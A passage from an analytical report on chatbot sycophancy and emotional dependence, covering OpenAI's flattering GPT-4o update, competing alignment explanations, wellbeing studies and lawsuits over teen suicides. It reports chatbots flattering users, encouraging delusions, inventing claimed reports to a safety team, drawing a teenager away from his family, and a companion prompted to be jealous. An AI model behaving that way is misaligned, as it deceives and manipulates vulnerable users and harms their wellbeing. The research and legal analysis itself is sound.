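Yudkowsky and Soares's conclusion concerns the model's behaviour rather than the number of people it harmed, so it does not depend on whether some of ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users would have become psychotic without it. They illustrate this with an invented man called John, who says that flattering vulnerable friends is harmful and then does exactly that. We would not want to give John power, even if every one of those friends had been close to a breakdown before he spoke to them.

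The third step is less certain. OpenAI withdrew HH quickly, but it went back to a version that Altman had called too flattering, because it was better at maths and coding. So some of the flattery that continued into May and June reflects what OpenAI was willing to tolerate, as well as what it couldn't fix. GPT-5 then reduced the flattery within months.

Yudkowsky and Soares had expected something like this. They thought companies would probably find ways to suppress the visible symptoms without changing the underlying drives. They may be right, but chatbots alone can hardly test this view, because continued flattery would support it and reduced flattery would do little to weaken it. They also say that nobody knows the cause. In *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, they suggest that ChatGPT may fail to apply what it knows six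 hours into a conversation, that it may be pursuing some particular kind of user satisfaction, or, more likely, that the cause is a mixture too complicated to guess.

They regard the flattery as an alignment failure, and therefore within the field's scope, but this gives them no special reason to work on dependence. A method that only stopped chatbots from flattering users would remove one of their examples without solving the problem that worries them.

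### Training that worked, on the wrong target

The same events can be read as a kind of success. OpenAI and its competitors trained their chatbots to be warm and enthusiastic, people responded well, and further training made the chatbots more so. Pleasing people too much is far closer to what anybody wanted than turning the universe into paperclips, the field's stock example of a machine pursuing a worthless goal. But people also like games built around gambling and feeds that never end. What people like can differ from what is good for them, and the gap can widen as a developer optimises harder for what people like.

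OpenAI's diagnosis fits this explanation well. Its staff concluded that they had given too much weight to the exchanges users liked, and users in the A/B test liked the result. Williams and colleagues had produced much the same effect with simulated users the year before. The explanation also fits the behaviour of Claude and Gemini in the reporters' test, because their developers train on human judgements too.

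But the new thumbs signal cannot be the whole cause, because GG was already too flattering before the April update added it, though older signals also measured whether users liked an answer. Many people also complained within hours, so the update did not simply give people what they wanted. Users in the A/B test may have liked each compliment on its own, while the complaints came from people who had seen a dozen in a row or had tried the chatbot on a deliberately stupid idea. One user asked about a café selling soggy cereal, and the chatbot said the idea had potential.

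Someone who accepts this explanation has a better reason than Yudkowsky and Soares do to study dependence for its own sake. Researchers would have to learn to distinguish what people like from what is good for them, build that distinction into a training objective, and check that the objective works without causing subtler failures. They would then have to persuade companies to use the result and users to choose it. More powerful systems will probably raise similar problems, so chatbots let researchers practise while mistakes can still be corrected, though this practice would help much less with a system that deceives its developers.

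### A trade-off the company accepted

The product explanation is that OpenAI knew agreeable chatbots can harm people and released one because people came back to it. The evidence is mostly the company's conduct. Its Model Spec said models should not be sycophantic, and its testers raised doubts about the update, but OpenAI launched it because users had reacted well. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), written by four former US government technologists, describes this sequence and adds that OpenAI had lost many of its safety staff and cut its safety testing in the preceding year. This lends the explanation some support, but the staff who left had mostly worked on more catastrophic risks and might not have caught the flattery.

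OpenAI employees had worried about such products long before. In 2020, some of them discovered how attached people were becoming to Replika, a companion app that then ran on OpenAI's technology. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that training chatbots to keep people coming back was risky, and that some of the harm was "not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". In an interview quoted by Longreads, Yudkowsky said that a person slowly going insane looks to a corporation like "an additional monthly user".

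The company says it optimises ChatGPT for retention, not engagement, meaning that it wants people to return regularly but not to stay for hours. This is a real difference, since Brooks's 14-hour days would conflict with that aim, but a man who comes back every night for three years would be consistent with it.

Accounts conflict over whether OpenAI staff had raised the problem of sycophancy before the April release, so it is unclear whether the company knowingly accepted a trade-off. OpenAI says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during its hands-on testing. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss it, which the article places before the launch. If they are right, the people who approved the release could at least have known about the problem. Adler has cautioned, in a passage quoted by Santa Clara University,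 that companies are more inclined to publish material that reflects well on them, but anonymous employees also have their own reasons for how they tell a story.

Rolling the update back within four days also doesn't look like a settled policy of trading users' welfare for growth. The product explanation is stronger for later events. By May the company knew GG was too flattering but kept it for its other strengths. By August the company had acknowledged in print that reducing flattery could lower user satisfaction, and in October it set a growth target because the less flattering model was unpopular.

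### What evidence would separate them

The explanations are partly compatible. Feedback training could have produced the flattery, managers could have released the update to increase usage, and the episode could still be a small example of models doing things their developers didn't choose. But the explanations lead us to expect different results from the same evidence.

| Evidence | If training produces drives nobody chose | If training rewarded the wrong thing | If the company accepted a trade-off |
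|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI retrains the April model with less weight on users' approval | Much of the flattery remains, or something equally strange replaces it | Flattery falls roughly in line with the weight | Flattery falls, and so do return visits |
| Internal messages from before the launch become public | Staff are surprised by the behaviour | Staff take users' approval as proof that the model helps them | Staff name the flattery and weigh it against usage |
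| A developer gives up some popularity to remove flattery | It keeps returning in unfamiliar situations | It returns until the developer finds a better measure of users' interests | Existing methods remove most of it |

Only OpenAI could run the retraining test, because it has not published the model's reward signals or how it weighted them. Georgetown Law asked the company who had approved the update, what it knew about sycophancy beforehand, which measures it used to decide on release, and how it checked that its corrections worked. Answers to the first two questions would mainly help to test the product explanation, while answers to the last two would also help to show whether the training methods were at fault.

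Some evidence on the last row already exists. 404 Media's *Researchers Simulated a Delusional User to Test Chatbot Safety* reports that researchers at City University of New York and King's College London had chatbots talk to an invented user with symptoms of psychosis. Grok and Gemini encouraged the delusions, while Claude and a newer ChatGPT model held back. If some companies can largely prevent this behaviour and others have not, effort and priorities probably explain much of the difference. However, a Stanford psychiatrist who helped compare GPT-5 with GPT-4o praised the newer model's advice but found that it could not detect harmful patterns over a long conversation. One would expect this gap if companies were fixing only the failures they could see.

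Adler doesn't choose between the explanations. He told Nolan that such cases probably result from a combination of product design, the models' own tendencies, the way some people talk to chatbots, and the support companies give those users. He also thought the problems were solvable, and was shocked that the leading companies had not solved them. For the April update, the evidence best supports a faulty reward combined with a launch decision that relied too heavily on popularity. Brooks's case gives Yudkowsky and Soares more support, because it is hard to see who at OpenAI could have wanted a chatbot that invents reports to the company's safety team. But a model trained to please people might have learned to give a distressed man the answer he was demanding.

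### A companion told to be jealous

In the summer of 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released a companion chatbot that behaved like a possessive romantic partner. Its system prompt included an instruction to be extremely jealous, which explained the behavior without any need to study its reward signals.

Suppose Owen tells this companion that he is going to the pub with Sam, and it replies sulkily, asking why Sam matters more than it does. Under intent alignment, with xAI as the designer, the companion is a success because it is trying to do what the company asked. The April version of GPT-4o may have been a failure under the same definition, since OpenAI had published a rule against sycophancy and then trained a model that broke it. But if OpenAI wanted users to keep returning more than it wanted the model to follow that rule, GPT-4o would also count as a success.

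This is a problem for anyone who wants intent alignment to deal with dependence. The companion seems more likely than GPT-4o to make Owen stay at home, yet only GPT-4o is misaligned under that definition. Under wellbeing-inclusive alignment, both would be misaligned if they damaged his lasting interests. Most regulators would also object to both in that case, and they could order xAI to rewrite the prompt without waiting for any research.

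The contrast between the two cases is imperfect. GPT-4o was also following an instruction, to match the user's vibe, and OpenAI probably did not foresee how much flattery would follow. Similarly, xAI asked for jealousy, perhaps because its customers enjoy the drama, and may never have considered whether they would stop seeing their friends. Owen may also have chosen the companion knowing that it was jealous. If his wants are the ones that count, the companion is doing what he asked, at least until he regrets not going to the pub.

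## 2025 and 2026: what studies found about dependence and wellbeing

In 2022, neither Christiano nor Casper could say how many people chatbots were harming, or how badly. In March 2025, a month before the flattering GPT-4o update, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published large studies of the question. OpenAI studied how people were already using ChatGPT, which then had more than 400 million weekly users, and the two teams ran a trial in which they told participants how to use it. They needed the trial because people who choose to spend hours with a chatbot may have differed from other people before they started using it.

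### What OpenAI saw on its own platform

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* describes how OpenAI ran automatic classifiers over more than 3 million conversations to look for signs such as a user expressing affection or the chatbot using a pet name. No human read the conversations. The researchers compared a random sample of people who used ChatGPT's voice mode with "power users", who had been among that mode's 1,000 heaviest users on at least one day. Adler later ran OpenAI's classifiers on Brooks's transcripts.

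Emotional conversations with ChatGPT were rare and concentrated among a small share of users. Even among about 6,000 power users, most people almost never triggered most of the classifiers for emotional content. The top tenth triggered them regularly, and a few people did so in more than half of their conversations. Over time, most people's rates stayed level or fell, while a small group's rose. The study could not determine whether ChatGPT or events in those people's lives had caused the rise.

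OpenAI also surveyed 4,076 people from the two groups. Power users were slightly more likely to call ChatGPT a friend and to be upset by changes in its voice or personality, but only a minority of either group saw it as a friend. Those who did also set off the classifiers more often, which suggests that the classifiers detect something real. The survey reached only people who answered a pop-up on the website, so it may have underrepresented users of voice mode, which was at first available only on phones.

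### What the trial randomised

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, report the trial in full. The teams recruited 2,539 people, of whom 981 finished and earned $100. Each participant received a ChatGPT account and had to use it for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers assigned two things at random:

- the version, which was text only, a voice with a distant and professional manner, or a voice with a more engaging manner than ChatGPT's usual one
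- the daily task, which was a personal topic such as a treasured memory, a practical one such as budgeting, or no set topic

This made nine groups of about 109 people. Questionnaires measured loneliness, socialising with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use of the chatbot.

Because users were randomly assigned, these groups can be compared directly. In their October 2025 revision, Fang and colleagues report no significant effect of the assigned conditions. Each version had about 327 users, so by a standard calculation, a comparison of two versions would detect a difference of 0.2 standard deviations about 80% of the time. It could easily miss a smaller difference, or a large effect on very few people.

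The first reports had suggested that the trial found more effects. *Investigating Affective Use* reports that, for the same amount of use, people assigned either voice were less lonely and less dependent than people assigned text. People assigned personal topics were lonelier but less dependent than people with no set topic. However, adjusting for the amount of use weakens the protection of random assignment, because the version someone receives may affect how long they use it. Suppose the engaging voice leads lonely people to talk for an hour, while everyone else stops after five minutes. Comparing its hour-long users with those of text would then mean comparing lonely people with people who just had a lot to ask.

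On average, participants were less lonely after four weeks, but they also socialised less. Everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so it can't be determined whether either change would have happened without one.

### Heavy use, which nobody assigned

The clearest pattern in the trial was that the heaviest users ended the month socialising less and reporting more dependence and more problematic use. Most participants spent little more than the required 140 minutes with the chatbot, but a few spent far more. The correlation between time spent and change in socialising was −0.217, so time accounted for just under 5% of the variation in how participants' socialising changed (0.217² ≈ 0.047).

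People who socialised less at the start also used the chatbot slightly more, with a correlation of −0.09. Fang and colleagues adjusted for initial socialising, and longer use still predicted less socialising at the end, so the initial difference does not account for the pattern, but something that happened during the month might. For example, someone whose relationship ends in the second week may see fewer people and talk to ChatGPT more, without either causing the other. For dependence and problematic use, the researchers took their first measurement at the end of week one, so they missed any change before then.

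The two studies together show how easily people's choices can look like an effect of the product. On the ordinary platform, voice conversations triggered most of the classifiers three to ten times as often as text conversations. When the researchers assigned people to voice or text, they found no clear evidence that voice makes people emotional, and emotional language was more common in the text version than with either voice. People who wanted an emotional conversation had apparently been choosing voice. Lonely people may similarly be choosing long conversations.

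### From 0.15% to 1.2 million people

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users show possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so this is about 1.2 million people. The finding can seem negligible or alarming depending on which figure is reported.

Neither figure measures how many users are dependent. A classifier works only from what people type, so it would miss Owen's empty Thursdays unless he mentioned them. It might flag Ruth, who is content with her companion. It would probably miss most of the dependent young adults in Milton and colleagues' survey, because they seldom used chatbots for company.

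Screening for a rare condition also produces many false alarms. As an invented example, suppose 400,000 users were unusually attached and the classifier caught 320,000 of them. If it wrongly flagged only about one in 900 of the remaining users, the total would reach 1.2 million, and nearly three quarters of them would be false alarms. The true number could just as well be higher than the estimate, if many attached people write to the chatbot in an ordinary tone.

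The estimate of 1.2 million people covers a single week. If the same people are counted every week, the total is roughly 1.2 million, and many of them may have a lasting problem. If most are counted for only one bad week, the total over a year is far higher, but far fewer people have a lasting problem. The estimate also doesn't show whether ChatGPT made anyone more attached than they would otherwise have been to something else.

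### When the chatbot changed overnight

Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and his colleagues analyzed 54,861 posts from Reddit forums about Replika and ChatGPT to study what happens when a company alters a chatbot that people are used to (described in Boles, 2026, *Chatbot attachment issues*). They compared the 30 days before and after each of two updates: Replika's abrupt removal of erotic role-play in February 2023, and OpenAI's release of GPT-5 in August 2025, which the company had advertised in advance.

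The share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% on the Replika forum and from 20% to 33% on the ChatGPT forum. Sadness and anger about loss rose too, and people wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else". Among the posts that expressed loss, about 20% on the Replika forum and 15% on the ChatGPT forum mentioned mental health, with terms such as "depressed" or "can't cope".

The updates came on known dates and were unrelated to how individual users were feeling, so they very probably caused most of the jump. The percentages can't be used to tell how many people were hurt, because they count posts, and an upset user may post ten times while a contented one posts nothing. De Freitas also notes that Reddit users are more likely to be heavy users, and that his team measured language and made no clinical assessments. Replika users reacted more strongly, which fits the app's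 focus on intimate relationships, but they also had less warning.

Like the protests over GPT-4o, this grief shows that people valued the chatbot, but it doesn't show that they depended on it. De Freitas says that attachment to an AI can bring real benefits and that the risk comes from users' exposure to whatever the company does next. *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* interprets the Replika users' distress as similar to withdrawal, though not clinically diagnosable. However, a forum post can't show whether its author is grieving or in withdrawal. *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief*, a systematic review of what happens when companions change or disappear, says that the available evidence does not establish a clinical disorder.

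### Companion users and teenagers

Estimates of how many people turn to chatbots for company are much higher when surveys also count personal advice, and none of the figures here measures dependence. Boles cites a poll in which 27% of Americans used chatbots for personal matters, including relationship advice and social connection. Nguyen and colleagues cite American surveys in which 4% of adults used them for companionship and 10% for emotional support or advice. Among teenagers, 12% used them for support or advice and 16% for casual conversation.

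Nguyen and colleagues annotated 114 conversation histories from dedicated companion apps. They found at least one behaviour relevant to emotional overreliance in 72 of them (63.2%) and observable harm in 12 (10.5%). No single behaviour reliably accompanied harm, which depended on how behaviours combined with factors such as distress, deference to the chatbot and a lack of other support.

The 63.2% figure is less alarming than it looks. In most of those 72 histories, people treated the chatbot as a real companion, which need not be a problem, and only 9.8% of users' messages contained any of the behaviours. The sample is also unusual because it consists of adults who agreed to share their conversations. Among the 63 participants whose records had usable dates, the median history covered about 2.4 hours and two sessions, which is too short to show whether someone can stop using the chatbot.

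Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026), in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, studied teenagers' use of AI companions through Reddit. They narrowed 895,600 posts from 260 forums to 3,930, from which they drew 17,053 quotations. Teenagers described finding comfort, exploring who they were and rehearsing difficult conversations, but also becoming dependent, replacing friends with the chatbot and falling behind at school. Knowing that the companion was artificial did not protect them from guilt or grief, which is some reason to doubt that an on-screen reminder of this would have helped.

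The study cannot show how common any of this is. The researchers selected posts partly by searching for words about attachment, distress and overuse, then used a model to extract quotations, with instructions to prioritize dependence. They also inferred the writers' ages from the text. In a check of 1,000 posts, about 95% of those their classifier labelled teen-relevant were labelled correctly, but it missed about a quarter of the teen-relevant posts.

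### Whether chatbots relieve loneliness

Many users say that chatbots help. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached* (Dolan, 2026) describes a survey of students who used Replika, in which 90% reported loneliness and 90% felt moderate to high social support from the chatbot. These students had chosen the app and kept using it, so the survey probably missed people who had quit because it disappointed them.

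Randomised trials avoid that problem. In one, reported by PsyPost, about half of 120 severely lonely college students talked regularly to Replika under a detailed plan that included sharing how they felt, and their loneliness eased. The experiment used a version of Replika that could choose from more than a million stored replies, so the result may not carry over to newer chatbots, which could be more comforting or more absorbing.

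Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues at the University of British Columbia and elsewhere ran a larger trial with 296 students in their first term. According to UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), the students spent two weeks either texting a randomly chosen fellow student, chatting with a supportive AI "friend" or writing one sentence a day in a journal. Only the students who texted a person became less lonely, and the chatbot did no better than the journal.

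The journal is a very useful comparison because people often report feeling better after any daily exercise they are asked to do. Without it, that improvement would look like an effect of the chatbot. But new students are surrounded by possible friends, and a stranger who texts every day for two weeks may become one. For someone housebound, the realistic alternative to a chatbot may be nobody. According to the abstract in beSpacific's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*, brief conversations with chatbots do bring immediate benefits, so Owen may well feel better at half past eleven every night and still be no less lonely in December.

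Guingrich and Graziano, in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, tested for both harm and benefit. They assigned 183 people to spend 21 days either chatting with a companion chatbot for at least ten minutes a day or playing word games. The chatbot had no significant effect on participants' social health or relationships. People who saw it as more humanlike reported larger effects on their interactions with family and friends, and people with a stronger desire for social connection were more likely to see it that way. The researchers did not assign people to see the chatbot as humanlike, so the link between seeing it that way and reporting larger effects, like the correlation with heavy use, may not be causal.

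### Whether loneliness or chatbot use comes first

Studies that follow people for longer can at least establish the order of events. Researchers measure loneliness and chatbot use several times. They then test, for example, whether someone's chatbot use in March predicts their loneliness in June, after accounting for how lonely they already were in March, and whether loneliness in March predicts use in June.

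The results disagree. The laboratory behind the texting trial also followed more than 2,000 people for a year, checking on them every quarter. According to 404 Media, it found that higher chatbot use was associated with greater loneliness. In a newsletter on recent research, Metko mentions a long-term study, possibly the same one, in which seeking social support from chatbots predicted an increase in loneliness. That would fit the worse version of Owen's story, in which the chatbot led him to withdraw.

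Other work supports the opposite order, in which distress comes before dependence. Huang, Lai and colleagues surveyed adolescents twice for *AI Technology Panic* (2024) and found that earlier mental health problems predicted later dependence on AI, but earlier dependence did not predict later mental health problems. Bengio and colleagues drew a similar conclusion about existing vulnerabilities and heavy use in their review. Dolan also describes a study in which people who worry about rejection reported more problematic chatbot use, particularly if they saw the chatbot as humanlike. If distress comes first, the heaviest users would be doing badly even if the chatbot had no effect on them.

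A meta-analysis of 21 papers by Dong and colleagues, cited in *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, found associations in both directions. This seems the most plausible result, since loneliness can lead people to use a chatbot, and using one can take up time they would have spent with others. But even if chatbot use predicts later loneliness, it may not cause it. Someone who loses a job in April might talk to a chatbot more in May and be lonelier by July because of the job loss.

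Some of the disagreement probably comes from how studies measure dependence. According to the same scoping review, many scales of AI dependence adapt older questionnaires about phones or social media, and those based on addiction symptoms may confuse emotional dependence with reliance for tasks. Other scales measure strong attachment but not dependence. A student who panics when the chatbot is down an hour before a deadline could get the same score as someone who has no other company, although we would expect loneliness to lead only to the second kind of dependence.

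### Whether it is attachment or addiction

In December 2026 Dolan reported on a review that questions the field's terminology. Onour Impram of Marmara University, Attila Szabo of Széchenyi István University and their colleagues examined 12 studies of robots and chatbots against strict psychological definitions. They concluded that people form personally meaningful connections with these systems, but that the studies do not show true attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction.

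The classic theory of attachment has four criteria. A person wants to stay close to the other, turns to them in distress, relies on them as a secure base for exploring the world, and suffers when separated. Owen clearly turns to the chatbot in distress, and the Replika users suffered when separated from theirs, but it is harder to argue that a chatbot gives Owen the confidence to explore when he has stopped going out. Addiction requires losing control, letting the use crowd out other priorities, or continuing despite real harm.

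The review usefully corrects papers that call any warm feeling attachment, but it is weaker as evidence that chatbots are harmless. It covers work up to 2025, two of the 12 studies had not been peer reviewed, and some concerned physical robots. The reviewers also lost the detailed records of their original search and do not claim to have found every relevant study. Most importantly, failing to find proof of a disorder in 12 studies does not show that the disorder doesn't exist, particularly if few researchers have tested for it properly.

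User dependence as defined here also doesn't require a diagnosis of attachment or addiction. Owen would be dependent even if a psychologist said he wasn't attached and a psychiatrist said he wasn't addicted. A diagnosis would affect his treatment more than the decision about whether to change the chatbot.

One result resembles addiction more closely. Addiction researchers distinguish wanting something from liking it, because a person can crave a drug more and more while enjoying it less. *When the market asks no price* reports that 23.4% of participants in an experiment by Kirk and colleagues came to want AI more while liking it less. We would hope to catch a sign like this before someone loses their friends. But we cannot tell from this percentage alone whether the AI's behaviour was responsible, because some people will report wanting more and liking less over time whatever they are using.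 We would need to compare it with the percentage among people who had used a less sociable AI.

### Which causal claims stand

The best-supported and narrowest claim is that abruptly changing a chatbot distresses some of the people attached to it. De Freitas and his colleagues found this reaction around two updates to very different products, and events in the users' own lives could not easily explain the timing.

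A few minutes of assigned chatbot use a day for about three weeks also probably does little to the average person's social life. But an average can hide effects on the few users who become strongly attached, and the dispute is about them. If OpenAI's 0.15% rate of heightened attachment applied to the 981 people in its trial with MIT, one or two of them would have shown it, and Guingrich and Graziano's chatbot group would probably have included no one who did. Such trials therefore tell us more about typical users than about strongly attached ones.

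It is unsettled whether chatbots relieve loneliness for longer than an evening. They may help severely lonely people, but the trial with the journal gives no reason to expect much benefit for students who could meet each other instead. The claim that heavy use causes dependence or loneliness is plausible but unproven, because none of these studies assigned people to heavy use. The association does appear repeatedly, and in the OpenAI and MIT trial it remained after adjusting for how much people socialised at the start.

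Both sides of the dispute about alignment rely on the claim that a chatbot's behavior can make people dependent who otherwise would not be. A researcher who wants to retrain the chatbot and a regulator who wants to order a redesign both assume that Owen would do better with a chatbot that behaved differently. There is little direct evidence for this. Cheng and colleagues showed that flattery raises people's stated intention to come back after one conversation. An engaging voice made no significant difference over a month.

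A better test would start with people who already have the problem. Researchers could recruit a few thousand heavy users who have tried to cut back and, with their consent, give half of them a chatbot trained not to flatter them or prolong conversations. After six months, they could compare how often people in each group see their friends. A company with hundreds of millions of users could find enough volunteers in a week.

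## 2024 to 2026: dependence as a matter for courts and consumer law

Courts and regulators can act before anyone runs such a trial. Since 2024, bereaved parents, state attorneys general and regulators in several countries have treated chatbots as consumer products whose makers are responsible for their design. In this view, Owen's chatbot is like a car with weak brakes, and its maker can fix it without first settling what alignment means.

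### The company's choices

People at the company chose much of what keeps Owen talking. A designer gave the chatbot its warm persona, and an engineer gave it a memory, so it can ask about Sam. Others scheduled the notification he gets at nine, set the minimum age and decided how to charge him. The company could change any of these within weeks without learning anything new about training models. The instruction that made xAI's companion jealous was the same kind of choice.

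Some of these choices are manipulative design patterns, features that steer people towards things they would not choose if they understood how the features worked. Megan Garcia sued the maker of the companion app Character.AI after her son's death. *Order* (2025), from the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida, summarises her claim that the app's characters stammered, typed "Uhm" and showed moving dots as if a person were at a keyboard. A progress bar would have shown users just as well that a reply was coming. She also alleges that many characters insisted they were real people.

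A company that earns more when Owen stays has little reason to give up such features on its own, especially after OpenAI's less flattering GPT-5 proved unpopular. A law can solve this problem by binding competitors too. When eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026, the company said it wanted to work with states on policies that "apply to the entire AI industry — not just one company", as *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports.

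On this view, alignment researchers can leave dependence to customers, regulators and legislators, as Christiano's division of labour would suggest. They would lose little by doing so, because other people in the company already control notification schedules and prices.

### How a design-defect claim works

American product liability law often lets an injured person sue a manufacturer without proving that anyone was careless. Under this rule, known as strict liability, it is enough to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury. The family of Zane Shamblin, who died by suicide at 23, is suing OpenAI partly on this basis. Their claim, as the law firm McGuireWoods (2025) describes it, shows the usual parts:

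1. The family must show that the design was defective. They argue that ChatGPT was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, and that its risks outweighed the benefits of designing it that way.
2. To support the second argument, they point to safer alternative designs that OpenAI could feasibly have used. These include a chatbot that really does end conversations about self-harm, better procedures for a crisis, and safeguards already in use elsewhere.
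3. They must show causation, meaning that the defective design contributed substantially to his death.
4. They claim separately that OpenAI failed to warn users about dangers it knew of or could have known of, including psychological dependency.

Plaintiffs usually add negligence claims, which do require them to show that the company was careless.

If Owen sued, he could argue that the flattery was a defect and that an honest version of the same chatbot was a safer alternative. Under strict liability, he would not have to prove what the company wanted, which can be decisive under intent alignment. A court could judge both the flattering GPT-4o and the jealous companion by whether their design was unreasonably dangerous. This is a considerable practical advantage of the consumer-protection framing.

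Causation would be harder for him to prove. Suppose, with invented figures, that 3 in 1,000 heavy users of the flattering version have a breakdown within a year, compared with 2 in 1,000 users of the honest version. Two of every three breakdowns among users of the flattering version would then have happened anyway, so the chance that flattery caused any particular one is about a third. A civil court usually requires a probability above half, so a plaintiff would need further evidence, such as a transcript in which the chatbot urged him on. But the same figures could be enough to justify a rule, because a regulator responsible for a million heavy users could prevent 1,000 breakdowns a year by requiring the honest version.

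A more basic problem for Owen is that product liability mainly compensates people for physical injury and property damage, while he has lost his Thursdays with his friends. The leading private cases concern deaths and severe breakdowns, and dependence figures in them as one step leading to the injury.

### What the Garcia case decided

Garcia's son, Sewell Setzer, downloaded Character.AI in April 2023, when he was 14 and the app was rated suitable for children of 12. She alleges that he became addicted within a couple of months. He spent more time alone in his room and left the school basketball team. He wrote in a journal that he could not go a day without a character modelled on Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*. The character asked him to stay loyal to it and not to entertain the romantic interest of other women. His therapist did not know about the app and blamed social media.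 In February 2024 his parents took away his phone. He found it five days later, exchanged a few last messages with the character and killed himself.

If these allegations are true, Sewell's case fits the definition of emotional dependence much better than Brooks's does, because Sewell could not easily stop using the app and it displaced his friends, sport and schoolwork. But the court had to treat the allegations as true because the defendants had asked it to dismiss the case before anyone had heard evidence. At that stage, a judge considers only whether the alleged facts, if proven, would support a legal claim.

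Character Technologies, which makes the app, argued that the First Amendment barred the claims and that the app was not a product. So did its founders and Google, which had licensed its technology. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed the wrongful death, negligence and product liability claims to proceed, as MLex's *Character Technologies, Google must face US claims over teen's suicide* (2025) reports. She dismissed the claim that the defendants had intentionally inflicted emotional distress, because their alleged conduct was not outrageous enough.

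Her most important ruling for later cases was that Character.AI is a product when a claim arises from defects in the app, but not when it arises from ideas or expressions within the app. Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* quotes her reasoning that the harmful conversations "were only possible because of the alleged design defects". Value the Markets' *In lawsuit over teen's death, judge rejects arguments* reports that she also wrote she was "not prepared" to hold that a chatbot's output is speech "at this stage". But she accepted that Character Technologies could rely on its users' right to receive speech, so the company could still make its constitutional argument.

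Her distinction works well for a missing age check, which has nothing to do with what a character says, but less well for Owen, an adult who complains that the chatbot agreed with him every night. Flattery is a general tendency of the trained model, which makes it look like a design feature. But people can observe it only in the sentences the model writes, and a company will argue that those sentences are expression.

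The defendants agreed to settle in January 2026, before any trial. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the court dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or seek to reopen the case. The Associated Press (2026) reported that the two companies also agreed to settle suits by families in Colorado, New York and Texas, and that the documents did not disclose the terms. The case produced an influential ruling on what counts as a product, but no finding that Character.AI made Sewell dependent or caused his death. At a trial, internal documents might have shown what the company's staff knew about dependence.

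### The Raine case and the suits that followed

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, began using ChatGPT regularly for homework in September 2024 and died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August. Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint* alleges that ChatGPT became his closest confidant and drew him away from his family. After Adam said he was close only to ChatGPT and his brother, the chatbot allegedly told him that his brother had met only "the version of you you let him see".

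The Raines blame five features for fostering dependency: lasting memory for personal details, human-like displays of empathy, sycophancy, a tendency to prolong conversations, and round-the-clock availability. They also allege that OpenAI weakened its rules on self-harm. In 2022 ChatGPT was supposed to refuse to discuss the subject. In May 2024, they say, OpenAI instead told it to help users feel heard and not to leave the conversation, and in February 2025 the company removed self-harm from its list of disallowed content. Adam went from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 by April. The timing suggests that the February change mattered, though a boy in deepening distress might have written more under any rules.

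Adam Raine's parents say ChatGPT was "functioning exactly as designed". Ifländer and colleagues similarly attribute emotional harms to systems "performing as designed". "As designed" can mean that the company wanted the user to become dependent, or only that the model did what its training rewarded. Only the first accusation contradicts the view that GPT-4o's flattery was an accident of training. The Raines make that accusation, but their strict liability claims could succeed without it.

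OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. According to Thubron, in *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*, the company argues that he misused the chatbot and broke terms of service that forbid asking it for advice about self-harm. It also says he told ChatGPT that his suicidal thoughts had begun at 11, that people he had turned to for help ignored him, and that he had increased the dose of a medicine that made him worse. If these last three claims are correct, his distress may have come before his dependence, which bears directly on causation. The public cannot check the claims because the chat logs are sealed. The argument about terms of service is weaker. Manufacturers generally have to allow for foreseeable misuse, and a company can easily foresee that an unhappy teenager will confide in a friendly chatbot.

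The Raines want damages and changes to the product. The changes include age verification, parental controls and an automatic end to conversations about methods of self-harm (Los Angeles Times, 2025). *OpenAI Sued Over ChatGPT’s Role in California Teen’s Suicide* (Godoy, 2025) reports that they also want a warning about psychological dependency. These changes might well save lives, but only the warning addresses dependence itself, and OpenAI could adopt them all and leave Owen's evenings almost unchanged.

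In February 2026 a California court coordinated twelve suits against OpenAI, according to the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) lists Allan Brooks's suit among them. Five of the eight cases in the plaintiffs' original motion concerned the deaths of people aged 16 to 48, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026).

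By December 2026, Judge Ethan Schulman had 33 suits before him, and the parties were still arguing over whether ChatGPT is a product or a service, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). If it is a service, the families lose their strict liability claims and must rely on negligence. Courts have typically treated software as a service, which gives OpenAI some precedent (*AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots*, 2026). OpenAI also argued that ChatGPT is a service that October in a Florida federal court, in suits over a mass shooting (Field, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*, 2026). Judge Conway's ruling on Character.AI does not bind the California court, which had yet to decide whether ChatGPT was defective or caused Adam's death.

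### What the social media cases add

The plaintiffs have a more encouraging precedent in social media. In 2026 a California jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harm to a young user, and in June the judge refused to overturn the verdict. Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation* explains that she relied on the difference between content and design, finding substantial evidence that Instagram's design features had harmed the plaintiff regardless of the content on the platform. Meta expects to win on appeal.

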